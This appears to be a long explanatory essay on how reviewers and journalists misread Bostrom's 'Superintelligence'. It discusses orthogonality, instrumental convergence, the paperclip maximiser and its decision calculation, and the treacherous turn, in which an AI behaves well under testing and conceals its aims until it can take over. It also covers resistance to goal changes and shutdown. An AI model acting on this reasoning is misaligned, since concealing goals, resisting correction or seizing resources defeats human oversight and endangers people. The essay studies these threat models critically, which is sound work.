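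Chapters 9 to 15 are about remedies. Besides sealing the machine off, Bostrom considers limiting its abilities, giving it incentives to cooperate, and installing tripwires that detect an attempt to break out. He also considers having it aim to do what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought more clearly, instead of giving it a fixed list of values that its makers might regret. In chapter 14, which is about society as a whole, he argues for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, for cooperation between rival projects, and for developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

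Brundage thought these chapters contained valuable ideas but found them short on detail. He wrote that none of the better solutions was ready to implement and that Bostrom offered few concrete proposals for governments or companies. That criticism is fair, and the lack of detail may have affected the coverage, since a paperclip factory that consumes the planet is easier to describe in a newspaper than a principle about the order in which technologies should arrive.

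At least one review mistook Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live in the future for an estimate of how many would be tortured. The Pacific Standard reviewer says Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that turns the reachable universe into a computer "solely to run simulations of people and torture them forever", and that he estimates the victims at 10 billion trillion trillion trillion trillion, or 10⁵⁸. The number comes from a box on what Bostrom calls the cosmic endowment, the resources in space that humanity's descendants could one day use. It is his low estimate of how many human lives those resources could support. Most of those lives could be happy, and he gives the figure to show how much people stand to lose. He does warn that the lives might turn out badly, and in chapter 8 he discusses an AI that mistreats simulated minds, so the reviewer probably combined two passages.

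### HuffPost's "more likely"

The headline on Miles's interview, "AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century", is a fair paraphrase because Bostrom does think AI "could" do this.

The article's bigger problem is how it compares two possible futures, one in which AI solves problems such as disease and hunger and one in which it takes over and possibly kills all or many humans. Miles writes, without quoting Bostrom, that "as it stands, the catastrophic scenario is more likely, according to Bostrom". In the book, Bostrom calls catastrophe "plausible" and doesn't compare the likelihood of the two outcomes.

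Bostrom may well have told her this. In the part of the interview she prints, he calls control of a superintelligence extremely difficult but "not impossible", and worries that nobody will have solved the problem by the time someone builds the machine. He says that perhaps six people in the world were working on it full time. Someone who believed all that in August 2014 could reasonably think catastrophe was the more likely outcome. But he also says that more researchers could improve the odds, and that if superintelligence doesn't arrive until the second half of the century, there could be time to raise a generation with enhanced intelligence who might solve the problem. "As it stands" suggests that the odds could change, but a reader can't tell from it what they depend on. As a report of the book, Miles's sentence leaves out the condition that the control problem remains unsolved.

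She also quotes Bostrom's account of how the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s after cars and tractors replaced them, and adds that the same dark outcome could happen to humans. The passage is from the chapter on a world with many competing machines and concerns wages and unemployment. A reader of the article would mistake it for part of the argument about one all-powerful AI.

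### Slate's "terrified"

Slate's excerpt, "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", also appears to circulate under the headline "Robots Aren't Out to Get You. You Should Be Terrified of Them Anyway." Bostrom opens the piece by rejecting two popular views. One is that an advanced machine would automatically know and care about human values. The other is that it would "want" to wipe people out, from revenge or an intrinsic desire to survive.

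Neither headline says that catastrophe is certain, and people can reasonably be terrified of something that probably won't happen, such as a plane crash. But both headlines leave out the condition that the control problem is unsolved. They apply to every superintelligent machine, including one whose makers had solved that problem, and Bostrom hopes somebody will build such a machine. "Terrified" is also an editor's idea of how readers should feel, and Bostrom later told Andy Fitch that panic wasn't needed.

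Other reviewers were just as strong in their wording but more accurate. *Machine Smart*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sums up Bostrom's conclusion as "We better be damn careful what kind of intelligent machines we build." That is a fair paraphrase because it allows for the possibility that people will be careful.

### Agar's "human extinction"

After quoting Bostrom's conclusion, Agar tells readers to read "existential catastrophe" as "human extinction". He was a philosopher writing in a peer-reviewed journal, so his paper isn't popular coverage, but he made explicit a substitution that journalists made without comment. The university argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* contains the same substitution.

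Agar had some reason to focus on extinction, since Bostrom says that humanity could easily become extinct, and that is the clearest example of what Bostrom fears. But extinction is only half of Bostrom's definition. On page 120 he describes a future "mostly void of whatever we have reason to value", which could still have people in it, as several of his examples do. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles, and one with the goal of making them happy puts electrodes in their brains. Agar repeats both examples three paragraphs after telling readers to think of extinction, although the victims in both are alive.

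His instruction therefore slightly contradicts the definition. The difference affects how people judge the danger, because a reader who thinks only of extinction may feel reassured by any future in which humans survive, even one in which machines manage them like livestock.

Agar thinks Bostrom conflates two claims. The first is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that aims to wipe out humanity. The second is that if a superintelligence had that aim, people could probably do little to stop it. Agar argues that Bostrom's thought experiments support only the second claim, which by itself gives no reason to delay AI research.

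Agar is right that "if" is different from "likely", but neither of Agar's claims is quite Bostrom's. Bostrom claims that if a superintelligence gained a decisive advantage and nobody had taken great care with its goals, catastrophe could well follow. His pi-calculating machine, for example, doesn't have the goal of wiping out humanity, but people die because it uses what they need. Bostrom's claim is stronger than Agar's conditional one, because carelessly chosen goals are much more common than the goal of wiping out humanity, but it is weaker than a forecast of catastrophe.

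### Where the gloomy reading has support

Bostrom uses the word "doom" in a chapter title. Both that title and the heading of the section containing the argument are questions, but readers remember "doom" more easily than a question mark. His wording also becomes stronger as the argument goes on. In chapter 8 he calls catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", and at the start of chapter 9 he considers what to do if it is "the default outcome". The "if" means he hasn't changed his position, but a hurried reader could easily miss it. Even Brundage, one of the book's most careful readers, says in his abstract that superintelligent machines will create catastrophic risks "if not properly managed", then writes a page later that Bostrom argues the default outcome is "likely to be catastrophic", which is a stronger claim than "plausible".

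One of the gloomiest lines attributed to Bostrom, "And so we boldly go toward our doom", comes from the abridged excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. The first edition of the book has "And so we boldly go—into the whirling knives" (p. 118). The excerpt replaces a grotesque image with a flat statement that sounds like a prophecy.

In both versions the sentence ends a story. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a future in which self-driving cars and military robots become safer as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is always safer. Critics who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, large industries have money at stake, and a new AI passes every test its makers give it. They release it, and it turns on them. The "we" in the sentence refers to the people in this story, who treat good behaviour in testing as proof of safety. Bostrom tells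 the story so that real developers won't make the same mistake.

His interviews are better evidence for the gloomy reading. In his 2014 interview on the Oxford University Press blog, he discussed whether people could switch off a superintelligence that didn't want to be switched off. He said that screenwriters design the plans of Hollywood's AIs to suit the plot, but "the plans created by a real superintelligence would very likely work". He told Miles that a sane and well-organised humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build one safely, perhaps wait another generation or two to check for mistakes, and then build it and "reap immense benefit". He added that humanity isn't able to pause.

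Bostrom sounds more pessimistic in these interviews than in the book, and a journalist who spoke to him in 2014 could have come away thinking that he expected the worst. That would be a fair impression of his mood, but he didn't call the outcome certain, and he was plainly trying to recruit people to work on the control problem. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) warned, with a hedge typical of Bostrom's writing at the time, that letting machines control the future would be risky because they "may not share our values".

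### The book that does make the stronger claim

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, comes much closer to the view newspapers attributed to Bostrom. Yudkowsky had influenced *Superintelligence*, and Bostrom thanks him in the acknowledgments. In both books, the machine kills people for the resources they live on, not out of hatred, and humanity gets only one attempt at controlling it. Steven Adler's review of the 2025 book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the second point with spaceflight. An agency that fails to land a spacecraft can pay for another try, but a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth.

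Bostrom was less confident of catastrophe than Yudkowsky and Soares are. He wrote that the first superintelligence "may" have an inhuman goal because such a goal is easier to build than a humane one. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence trained by current methods would have goals that match human values, because developers can train a system to be competent but can't choose what it ends up wanting. They add, as Adler reports, "We wish we were exaggerating." Bostrom thought a pause would be sensible but impossible and put his hopes in research on the control problem, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt large-scale development of general AI everywhere, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

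Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't say that humanity is doomed. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and they limit the claim to superintelligence built with something like present techniques and understanding. They campaign for a halt because they think people could still choose not to build it. Attributing their claim to Bostrom contradicts *Superintelligence*, and reporting that they consider extinction inevitable leaves out the condition.

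### Bostrom on risk and delay since 2024

Bostrom has since shifted his emphasis toward the benefits of AI. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well and machines could do all the work. The headline of his more recent interview with the Swiss site watson translates as "Humans could benefit from AI for thousands of years".

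*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper, contains Bostrom's clearest argument about what would be lost by never building superintelligence. He treats the probability of catastrophe as a variable and asks how much risk would be worth taking for the sake of people alive now. Without superintelligence, all of them will die eventually, most within a few decades, so he compares building it to having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal illness.

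A simple calculation shows why considering only the life expectancy of people alive today favours speed. Suppose that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a friendly superintelligence would raise this to 400. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it gives an average of (1 − p) × 400 years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 0.9. On these invented figures, people who cared only about how long they could expect to live should accept any risk of death below 90%. The paper's more careful models can still support a late pause, because waiting can make the machine safer and a small reduction in p is worth many years of life.

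In 2014 Bostrom had told Miles that a sane humanity might wait an extra generation or two after solving the control problem, by which time most adults alive today would be dead. The 2026 paper looks like a change of mind, and to some extent it probably is, but the 2014 book already has a section called "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. If future generations also count, even a long delay would be a small loss compared with extinction, which would prevent all the lives that the cosmic endowment could support. A news story that presented the 2026 paper as Bostrom's overall verdict on how fast to go would therefore also omit a condition, that the argument takes a person-affecting view.

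## Whether the book describes a malevolent machine

Bostrom's argument for catastrophe doesn't require a machine that hates anyone. In his example, a machine built to calculate pi kills people for the resources they use, and it would dismantle a mountain for the same reason. Many critics nevertheless took the worry he raised to be a fear of evil machines, and some journalists repeated this. Others made almost the opposite mistake and imagined a machine not intelligent enough to understand its instructions. Bostrom addresses both ideas in chapters 7 and 8, though some of his vocabulary there encouraged the idea of an evil machine.

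### Why intelligence doesn't settle the goal

Chapter 7 follows a paper with the same title, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which begins with a warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human minds to other things. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours among all possible minds, despite their apparent differences, because their brains have nearly the same structure. An evolved alien might at least care about food, injury and its young, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky, who noted that the covers of old science fiction magazines occasionally showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had given the monster a human man's desires without asking why it would have them.

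In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, set at right angles, on which almost every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can apply to any goal. Brundage gives the example of someone as clever as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard.

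The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent machine that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Superintelligence 9*, a set of notes for an online reading group, places these qualifications on page 107 of the book. The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote to the paper that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, even for people who know how to build the intelligent part.

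Bostrom argues that intelligence makes a machine neither malicious nor kind, so a superintelligence could have cruel goals. An article would contradict him by predicting an evil superintelligence or by claiming that he had ruled one out.

Some readers accept that a clever machine needn't be cruel but can't believe that it might be indifferent. A commenter on Oxford University Press's interview with Bostrom called his paperclip example nonsensical, arguing that a superhuman intelligence would recognise the beauty in all living things and would not have such an unintelligent goal. Bostrom's answer draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire to go with it. On Hume's view, a machine could know that people are valuable and not act on that knowledge.

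Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. It also holds if some other desire is strong enough to override the moral belief, if a machine can be very intelligent without acquiring that belief, or if its design is so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires. He also allows that such a machine might be irrational in some deeper sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be superb at planning, which is the ability that makes a superintelligence dangerous.

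Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the philosopher John Danaher's blog, notes that Bostrom never seems to define a final goal in the book, and that his replies to critics rely on the possibility of goals that never change and outweigh everything else. Danaher stresses that Bostrom supposes only that programmers could give a machine such goals.

Petersen (2016) makes a more ambitious objection in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He starts from Bostrom's concession that nobody could write out a complex human goal in full, so the machine would have to learn it. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts if it could never hold paper. A learner has to settle these questions by making its goals fit together with one another and with its beliefs. Petersen thinks this amounts to reasoning about what to want, which is where ethics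 could come in. He also follows the philosopher Sharon Street in doubting that someone with the Tuesday preference could plan well. She would book a painful operation for Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, knowing that on the day she would be horrified and cancel, so she would have to plot against her future self.

Petersen concludes that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. His argument makes it harder to think of goals as something builders install once and the machine never examines. But an agent's goals can be both consistent and horrible. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. To argue that coherence leads to decency, Petersen needs a further assumption about what any superintelligence would believe.

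### Five means to almost any end

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do, even if it could have almost any goal. The builders may know what goal they successfully gave it. A machine copied from a human brain may have inherited human motives. When nobody knows the goal, we can still ask what nearly every goal would require. Bostrom answers this with the instrumental convergence thesis, in which he names five subgoals that agents with very different goals would probably share.

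An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it may try to preserve itself without fearing death or valuing its own life. It may also accept its own end if that doesn't harm the goal. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom describes an AI that is indifferent to being shut down because it expects the programmers to build a successor with similar aims.

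Keeping its goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, is a more basic need for software than survival, since a program can copy itself. A machine that wants paperclips can work out that if somebody gives it a new goal tomorrow, there will be fewer paperclips, which is a loss by the goal it has today. A machine might still change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, because it had a final goal of becoming compassionate, or to discard part of a goal that was unlikely to matter enough to justify storing it.

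Better thinking usually leads to better decisions, so many agents would try to become more intelligent. But an agent with reliable advisers might not bother. Bostrom cites the sea squirt as an example of an animal that gives up intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain.

Better technology gets more out of the same materials, but whether it is worth having depends on whose goals are in question. Mechanised looms threatened to make the handloom weavers' craft worthless, so the weavers who opposed them weren't necessarily ignorant or irrational.

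The last of the five instrumental goals is acquiring resources. Bostrom thinks we should expect even a superintelligence without rivals to want more than the computers it runs on. With advanced technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and launching one self-copying space probe could begin the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet or to calculate better ways of running it.

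Bostrom states several limits to this reasoning. A machine with no easy way to gather resources might not pursue them, and neither might one that arrived after its competitors had taken everything. He admits that nobody fully understands how other powerful machines would change the calculation. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, adds that an aversion to risk, a short time horizon or a goal that is easy to satisfy would also make large investments less attractive. The thesis therefore covers a wide range of goals and situations, but it may not apply to a machine with a small task and a short deadline.

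The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote the pioneering papers on the subject, called these shared means "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the term because a drive sounds like an urge that the agent feels and has to resist. Few people have a drive to fill in a tax return, for example. They do it because not doing it would cause trouble that interferes with things they care about. Thinking of a superintelligence as greedy or power-hungry repeats the mistake of treating these means as urges.

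### The paperclip example

An interviewer for Oxford University Press asked Bostrom whether a superintelligence would be evil. "Hopefully it will not be!" he answered, and explained that most final goals aren't evil in themselves but would lead to humanity's destruction if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. His example was a machine that maximises the number of paperclips.

Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) explains the paperclip scenario well. A machine is given the harmless goal of getting as many paperclips as possible, and it begins to collect them. It works out that it would get more if it were smarter, so it improves itself. As its power grows, it also buys and steals paperclips, and it may end up turning the whole planet into a paperclip factory. According to Bostrom, people matter to this machine because they might switch it off, which would mean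 fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use.

A rough calculation shows what part ill will plays in the machine's decision. Suppose that it will make N paperclips if nobody interferes, that there is a probability q that people will switch it off first, and that an attempt to get rid of people would succeed with probability s. If the attempt fails, they switch the machine off and it makes nothing. Leaving out the atoms, its two options are worth:

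leave people alone: (1 − q) × N

try to remove them: s × N

The machine makes the attempt if s is greater than 1 − q. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that people will switch it off, it has to be more than 99% sure of success. Human deaths count as neither a gain nor a loss in this calculation. If offered a way to make the same N paperclips with everybody safe, the machine would have no reason to refuse. A machine that hated people would lose something it wanted by accepting. But an indifferent machine would still kill everyone for one extra paperclip.

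Bostrom uses the paperclip machine to show that harm doesn't require malice, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether anyone would build one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* asked everyone to drop the example, arguing that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals and settle for good enough results. That is a reasonable criticism of the example as a forecast.

### Alpha males, selfish programs and ants

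Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, made the best-known accusation of anthropomorphism in Edge.org's discussion "The Myth of AI". People who fear AI, he wrote, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped a certain species of primate, and asked why a superhumanly intelligent robot would want to depose its masters or massacre bystanders. He found it telling that prophets of doom couldn't imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no burning desire to dominate. He allowed for a human villain, but thought it very unlikely that a "Dr. Evil" could recruit a secret and competent team, avoid every blunder and release an army of killer robots.

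Muehlhauser, replying for MIRI, pointed out that Pinker had accepted the orthogonality thesis without naming it when he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bostrom would agree with that sentence, but he and Pinker draw different conclusions from it. Pinker infers that a machine would have no reason to take over unless somebody gave it a desire for power. The machine in Bostrom's chapter 7 has no such desire, and takes control because doing so helps with whatever else it is trying to do. It doesn't need a malicious designer either, since its makers could be an ordinary paperclip company.

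As a description of *Superintelligence*, Pinker's charge contradicts the text. Muehlhauser thought some of the contributors probably hadn't had time to read the book. His own summary, though, is more sweeping than Bostrom's. He wrote that AIs will wipe people out because that is the most effective way to satisfy "almost any possible goal function". He left out the condition that the machine must be powerful enough to succeed, and he did not mention rivals.

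In the same discussion, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to a different part of the argument. He described the usual frightening scenario, in which an AI reprograms itself so that outsiders can't alter it. He said that people conjecture this to be a "selfish move", but that it was unclear how an unalterable program would be an advantage to an AI. Muehlhauser answered with Bostrom's point about keeping goals, and added that a machine might welcome changes from someone it trusted to do a better job than it could. "Selfish" is the wrong word because resisting changes serves the machine's goal rather than the machine itself. A machine that lets its makers shut it down because their next model will carry on the same work is acting unselfishly, but it is just as dangerous.

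Three years later Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, repeated the charge and quoted Pinker in support. He wrote that anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be evil in any emotional sense is assuming that it has "acquisitiveness, competitiveness, vengeance, and bellicosity", which no programmer would bother to include. Bostrom's argument has no counterpart to vengeance or bellicosity. It does have counterparts to the first two, since he expects a machine to gather resources and remove threats, but he thinks it would work out these means for itself without anyone programming them in.

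*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, answers Shermer with a comparison to ants. When people want to build suburbs where ants want to build colonies, the ants die under the bulldozers, "not because we hate ants" but because people are much better at changing the landscape. Shermer also claimed that a machine without emotions couldn't do anything. Torres responds by repeating the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström's question of whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target.

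The ants illustrate harm without hatred well, but they didn't create the people who drive the bulldozers. The makers of a superintelligence would have a chance to shape its goals first, which half of Bostrom's book is about. Torres is less convincing on how exact they would have to be. Torres writes that dialling nine of the ten digits in a phone number doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the right person, and that a superintelligence whose values were 90% right might be no better. But some things do work when they are 90% right, and the comparison doesn't show whether human values are among them. Torres also says Bostrom believes the default outcome "will be" doom, but Bostrom poses this as a question.

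### Brooks, Bailey and the word "malevolent"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks set out the evil-machine reading most fully in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). He complained of a spate of articles about "malevolent AI" and wrote that "worrying about AI that will be intentionally evil to us is pure fear mongering." He argued that a machine would need its own intentions and an understanding of human goals to be evil towards people, and he thought both were probably centuries away.

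Brooks doesn't mention Bostrom in the essay, but readers could easily connect it to his book because the articles Brooks was complaining about appeared in the months after the book came out. Motherboard praised the essay as an "internet suplex" against fears of a robot that could recognise people as human and "want to destroy us".

Brooks's own example fits poorly with his conclusion. He says that a Roomba doesn't know that humans exist and treats a person in its path like a chair leg or any other obstacle. He offers this as reassurance, which is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner. Bostrom fears a machine that knows people exist and is vastly more capable than a Roomba, yet gives them no more weight in its goals than the furniture. Brooks is right that such a machine would need to understand people to outwit them, but it wouldn't need to dislike them.

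MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) lists the belief that safety researchers fear "malevolent" AI as one of three misconceptions. It also criticises the philosopher John Searle's review of the book, which objected that a machine without consciousness can't have a real malicious motive. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell's reply to Brooks and others, which explains mathematically how harm can arise without malice. A system optimising an objective that involves only k of the n things it can affect will often push the rest to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the solution may be terrible for them. Torres's example of a self-driving car fits this description. If the only instruction is to reach the airport as fast as possible, the car sacrifices the passenger's comfort and the safety of pedestrians because neither is part of its objective.

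In his review for Reason, Ronald Bailey reports that if humanity fails to meet the challenge, "malevolent or indifferent" AI will probably destroy it. This is a fair paraphrase, since the orthogonality thesis allows for a malevolent machine and Bailey includes the indifferent one that Bostrom worries about. He also describes the indifferent kind accurately, as a machine that might make the Earth uninhabitable by covering it with solar panels. Later he drops "indifferent" and writes that Bostrom looks at ways to protect humanity "from a malevolent superintelligence". Bostrom intends those methods for any superintelligence whose goals might differ from its makers', so the later sentence misstates the book. A reader who skimmed the review would probably remember "malevolent", which appears twice.

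### "It strikes"

Bostrom calls the moment when a machine stops cooperating "the treacherous turn". While the AI is weak it behaves well, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. When it is strong enough, it "strikes" "without warning or provocation" and begins to remake the world according to its values. Treachery normally means betraying someone who is owed loyalty, and "strikes" suggests an attack. Bailey also quotes Bostrom's warning that people aren't secure against "a super intelligent schemer and persuader". In the 2012 paper, a machine's behaviour takes "a sinister turn" when it no longer gains from cooperating. Bostrom's wording in these passages gives journalists some reason to see the machine as a villain.

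The paperclip calculation accounts for the same behaviour without malice. While the machine is weak, s is close to zero and cooperating is the better option. As the machine becomes more capable, s rises and at some point passes 1 − q. The machine then stops cooperating, although its goal has stayed the same.

Hatred differs from strategic concealment. It is usually a response to something the other side did or is, and people who hate will often hurt themselves to hurt an enemy. Someone who conceals a plan for strategic reasons does so for as long as it helps. A poker player who hides a good hand need not dislike the other players. The difference matters to anyone trying to prevent the harm, because treating the machine kindly wouldn't remove its reason to act. Watching it behave well wouldn't reveal much about its goals either, since a weak machine would be helpful whether its goals were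 good or bad.

Sometimes a treacherous turn involves no concealment. The excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the only way to do that is to answer questions helpfully, be pleasant and earn money, and it does all of these sincerely. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. It had not been hiding a plan before then, so "treacherous" is a poor name for what it does next.

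An article can fairly say that Bostrom's machine might hide its intentions until it is strong. Saying that it would bear people ill will contradicts the book, though Bostrom's use of the word "strikes" makes the mistake understandable.

### The literal-minded genie

The sponsor's electrodes and the faces paralysed into permanent smiles are both cases of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the terms of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. Danaher explains in an essay for IEET that the programmers could forbid direct interference with facial muscles, but the AI could then get around the ban by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

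These examples remind many readers of a genie. Brundage makes the comparison in his review, and Russell refers to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. The comparison is useful, but it suggests that the machine has failed to understand the wish. Chen comes close to this misreading when she reports Bostrom as saying that the danger comes from an agent that "lacks common sense". *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay attacking such scenarios, nicknames one of them the "Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip", and finds another version in a MIRI guide, where a machine told to maximise happiness rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. The nickname suggests a machine that means well but is badly confused.

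Pinker built a second objection on this picture. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that the scenarios refute themselves because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding what people wanted.

Bostrom considers the second half of this objection in chapter 8. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he writes, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do "what the programmers meant when they wrote the code". Similarly, a tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended, but her job is to save her client money, so that knowledge doesn't stop her and may even help her find the gap. The text therefore contradicts reading the machine as a stupid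 genie that misunderstands a wish. It also contradicts reading it as a trickster, since fictional genies often twist a wish on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson, though Bostrom's word "perverse" unfortunately fits that reading well.

Bostrom answers the point about testing with the treacherous turn. A machine that understood its makers' intentions would also understand what they hoped to see in a test.

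Pinker's objection does raise a harder question. If the machine knows what its makers meant, why couldn't they make doing what they meant its goal? Bostrom takes this seriously, and Bailey quotes a version of the idea from the book, in which the makers tell the AI to achieve whatever they "would have wished" if they had thought about it long and hard. The difficulty is installing that goal while the machine is still too weak to resist. In 2014 Bostrom assumed that this would mean defining words such as "happiness" in code, and Petersen quotes his remark that programming languages have no such terms built in. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought the problem overrated, arguing that anyone who can specify "make ten paperclips" can also specify "without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world".

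Language models have strengthened the commenter's position, because they learn to understand ordinary words fairly well before anyone trains them towards a particular goal. Bostrom said that a superintelligence would understand people and might not care, but some readers now say the book got this wrong, as though he had said that machines wouldn't understand people until it was too late. Developers can now refer to happiness without first defining it in code. It is still an open question whether training then makes a model pursue what the word means or only something that looked the same during training, and Bostrom's argument depends on the answer.

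In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner questions the idea of violated intentions by asking what the programmers' intention was supposed to be. Someone who asks a friend for a sandwich without mentioning that he is a vegetarian can hardly say the friend violated his intentions by making ham and cheese. Programmers also can't foresee everything a machine may do. An agent with three possible actions can chain them into 88,572 different sequences of up to ten steps (Wolf-Brenner says only "well over 500"). The designers of the Go program AlphaGo hadn't intended the 37th move of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished him, and they were delighted by it.

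Wolf-Brenner is right that "unintended" covers too much, and he suggests separating it from "unanticipated". Most of Bostrom's examples hold up under that distinction. AlphaGo's designers didn't anticipate the move but would have approved of it, while nobody who asked for smiles would approve of paralysis. A solution is perverse when the people who set the goal would have rejected it had they foreseen it. By that test the sandwich is perverse, even though the cook did nothing wrong.

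A machine that cared about its instructions could still cause problems for its makers. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer reverses Torres's comparison and puts the ants in charge. He distinguishes whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow people's instructions from whether people could give it sensible ones. Ants with a perfectly loyal human servant would have trouble telling him anything useful about most of what he can do.

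## Whether the book depends on conscious machines

Several of Bostrom's critics assumed that a superintelligent machine would have to be conscious. In the 2014 essay that MIRI answered, Rodney Brooks wrote of "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence", as though a machine could not be intelligent without feeling and will. If that were true, anyone who doubted that a computer could feel would have a reason to dismiss the danger. Bostrom treats intelligence and feeling as separate, and his argument for worrying about superintelligence is the same whether or not the machine feels anything.

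### Four meanings of "self-aware"

Someone who calls a machine self-aware may mean that it is intelligent, that it pursues goals, that it has a model of itself, or that it has subjective experience. Intelligence here is skill at predicting what will happen and deciding what to do. An agent pursues a goal if it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal. It has a model of itself if its picture of the world includes itself. It has subjective experience if being that agent feels like something, as having a toothache does. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia.

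A chess program is intelligent, though only at chess, and its goal is to win. It keeps track of its own pieces but not of the computer it runs on, so it barely has a model of itself. Hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low has more of a self-model but much less intelligence. A mouse can't play chess but probably feels pain.

Now imagine a planner with general intelligence that feels nothing at all. It lists the actions open to it, estimates how likely each one is to lead to each possible result, and takes the action with the highest average score by the standard of its goal. Suppose it runs a factory and its goal is to make screws. It will make 1,000 if nothing interrupts it, but there is a 5% chance that a power cut will shut down the planner itself before production starts. A generator would reduce that chance to 1% but cost as much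 as ten screws. The two options are worth:

no generator: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 screws

generator: 0.99 × 990 ≈ 980 screws

The planner buys the generator because it takes into account that a power cut could stop it from working. A planner with no model of itself would overlook that risk, compare 1,000 screws with 990, and save the money. The planner must therefore represent itself to count its own survival as useful, but the calculation doesn't involve conscious experience. If the planner also dreaded power cuts, it would make the same choice unless the dread altered its goal or its estimates.

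A capable planner would also need models of other minds. Bostrom told Fitch that the word "empathy" covers two different traits, the ability to understand what people feel and the tendency to care about it. Psychopaths can be very good at reading people and use that skill to manipulate them. He expected a sufficiently advanced AI to understand people at least as well as any human does, but thought it would care about them only if its designers succeeded in making it care.

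### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom defines superintelligence by its performance, and on page 22 he writes that this definition is "noncommittal regarding qualia". He allows that a superintelligence's capacity for experience might matter greatly for some questions, especially moral ones. But the book is mainly about what could bring superintelligence into existence and what would follow, so he leaves the metaphysics of mind aside. In an endnote on page 265, he says he thinks a machine could have "true intentionality", the philosophers' term for a thought's really being about something. He notes that the philosopher John Searle disagrees, but he considers the matter irrelevant to his concerns.

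Bostrom had held this position for at least sixteen years. Bostrom (1998) wrote in *FAQ*, a message posted on 4 August of that year, that his definition "leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious". The definition in his *How Long Before Superintelligence?* has almost the same clause. It also leaves open what the superintelligence would be made of, and he lists cultured brain tissue as one possibility.

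The older definitions require a superintelligence to outperform even the most capable people at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The book's definition refers only to "virtually all domains of interest" and doesn't list examples.

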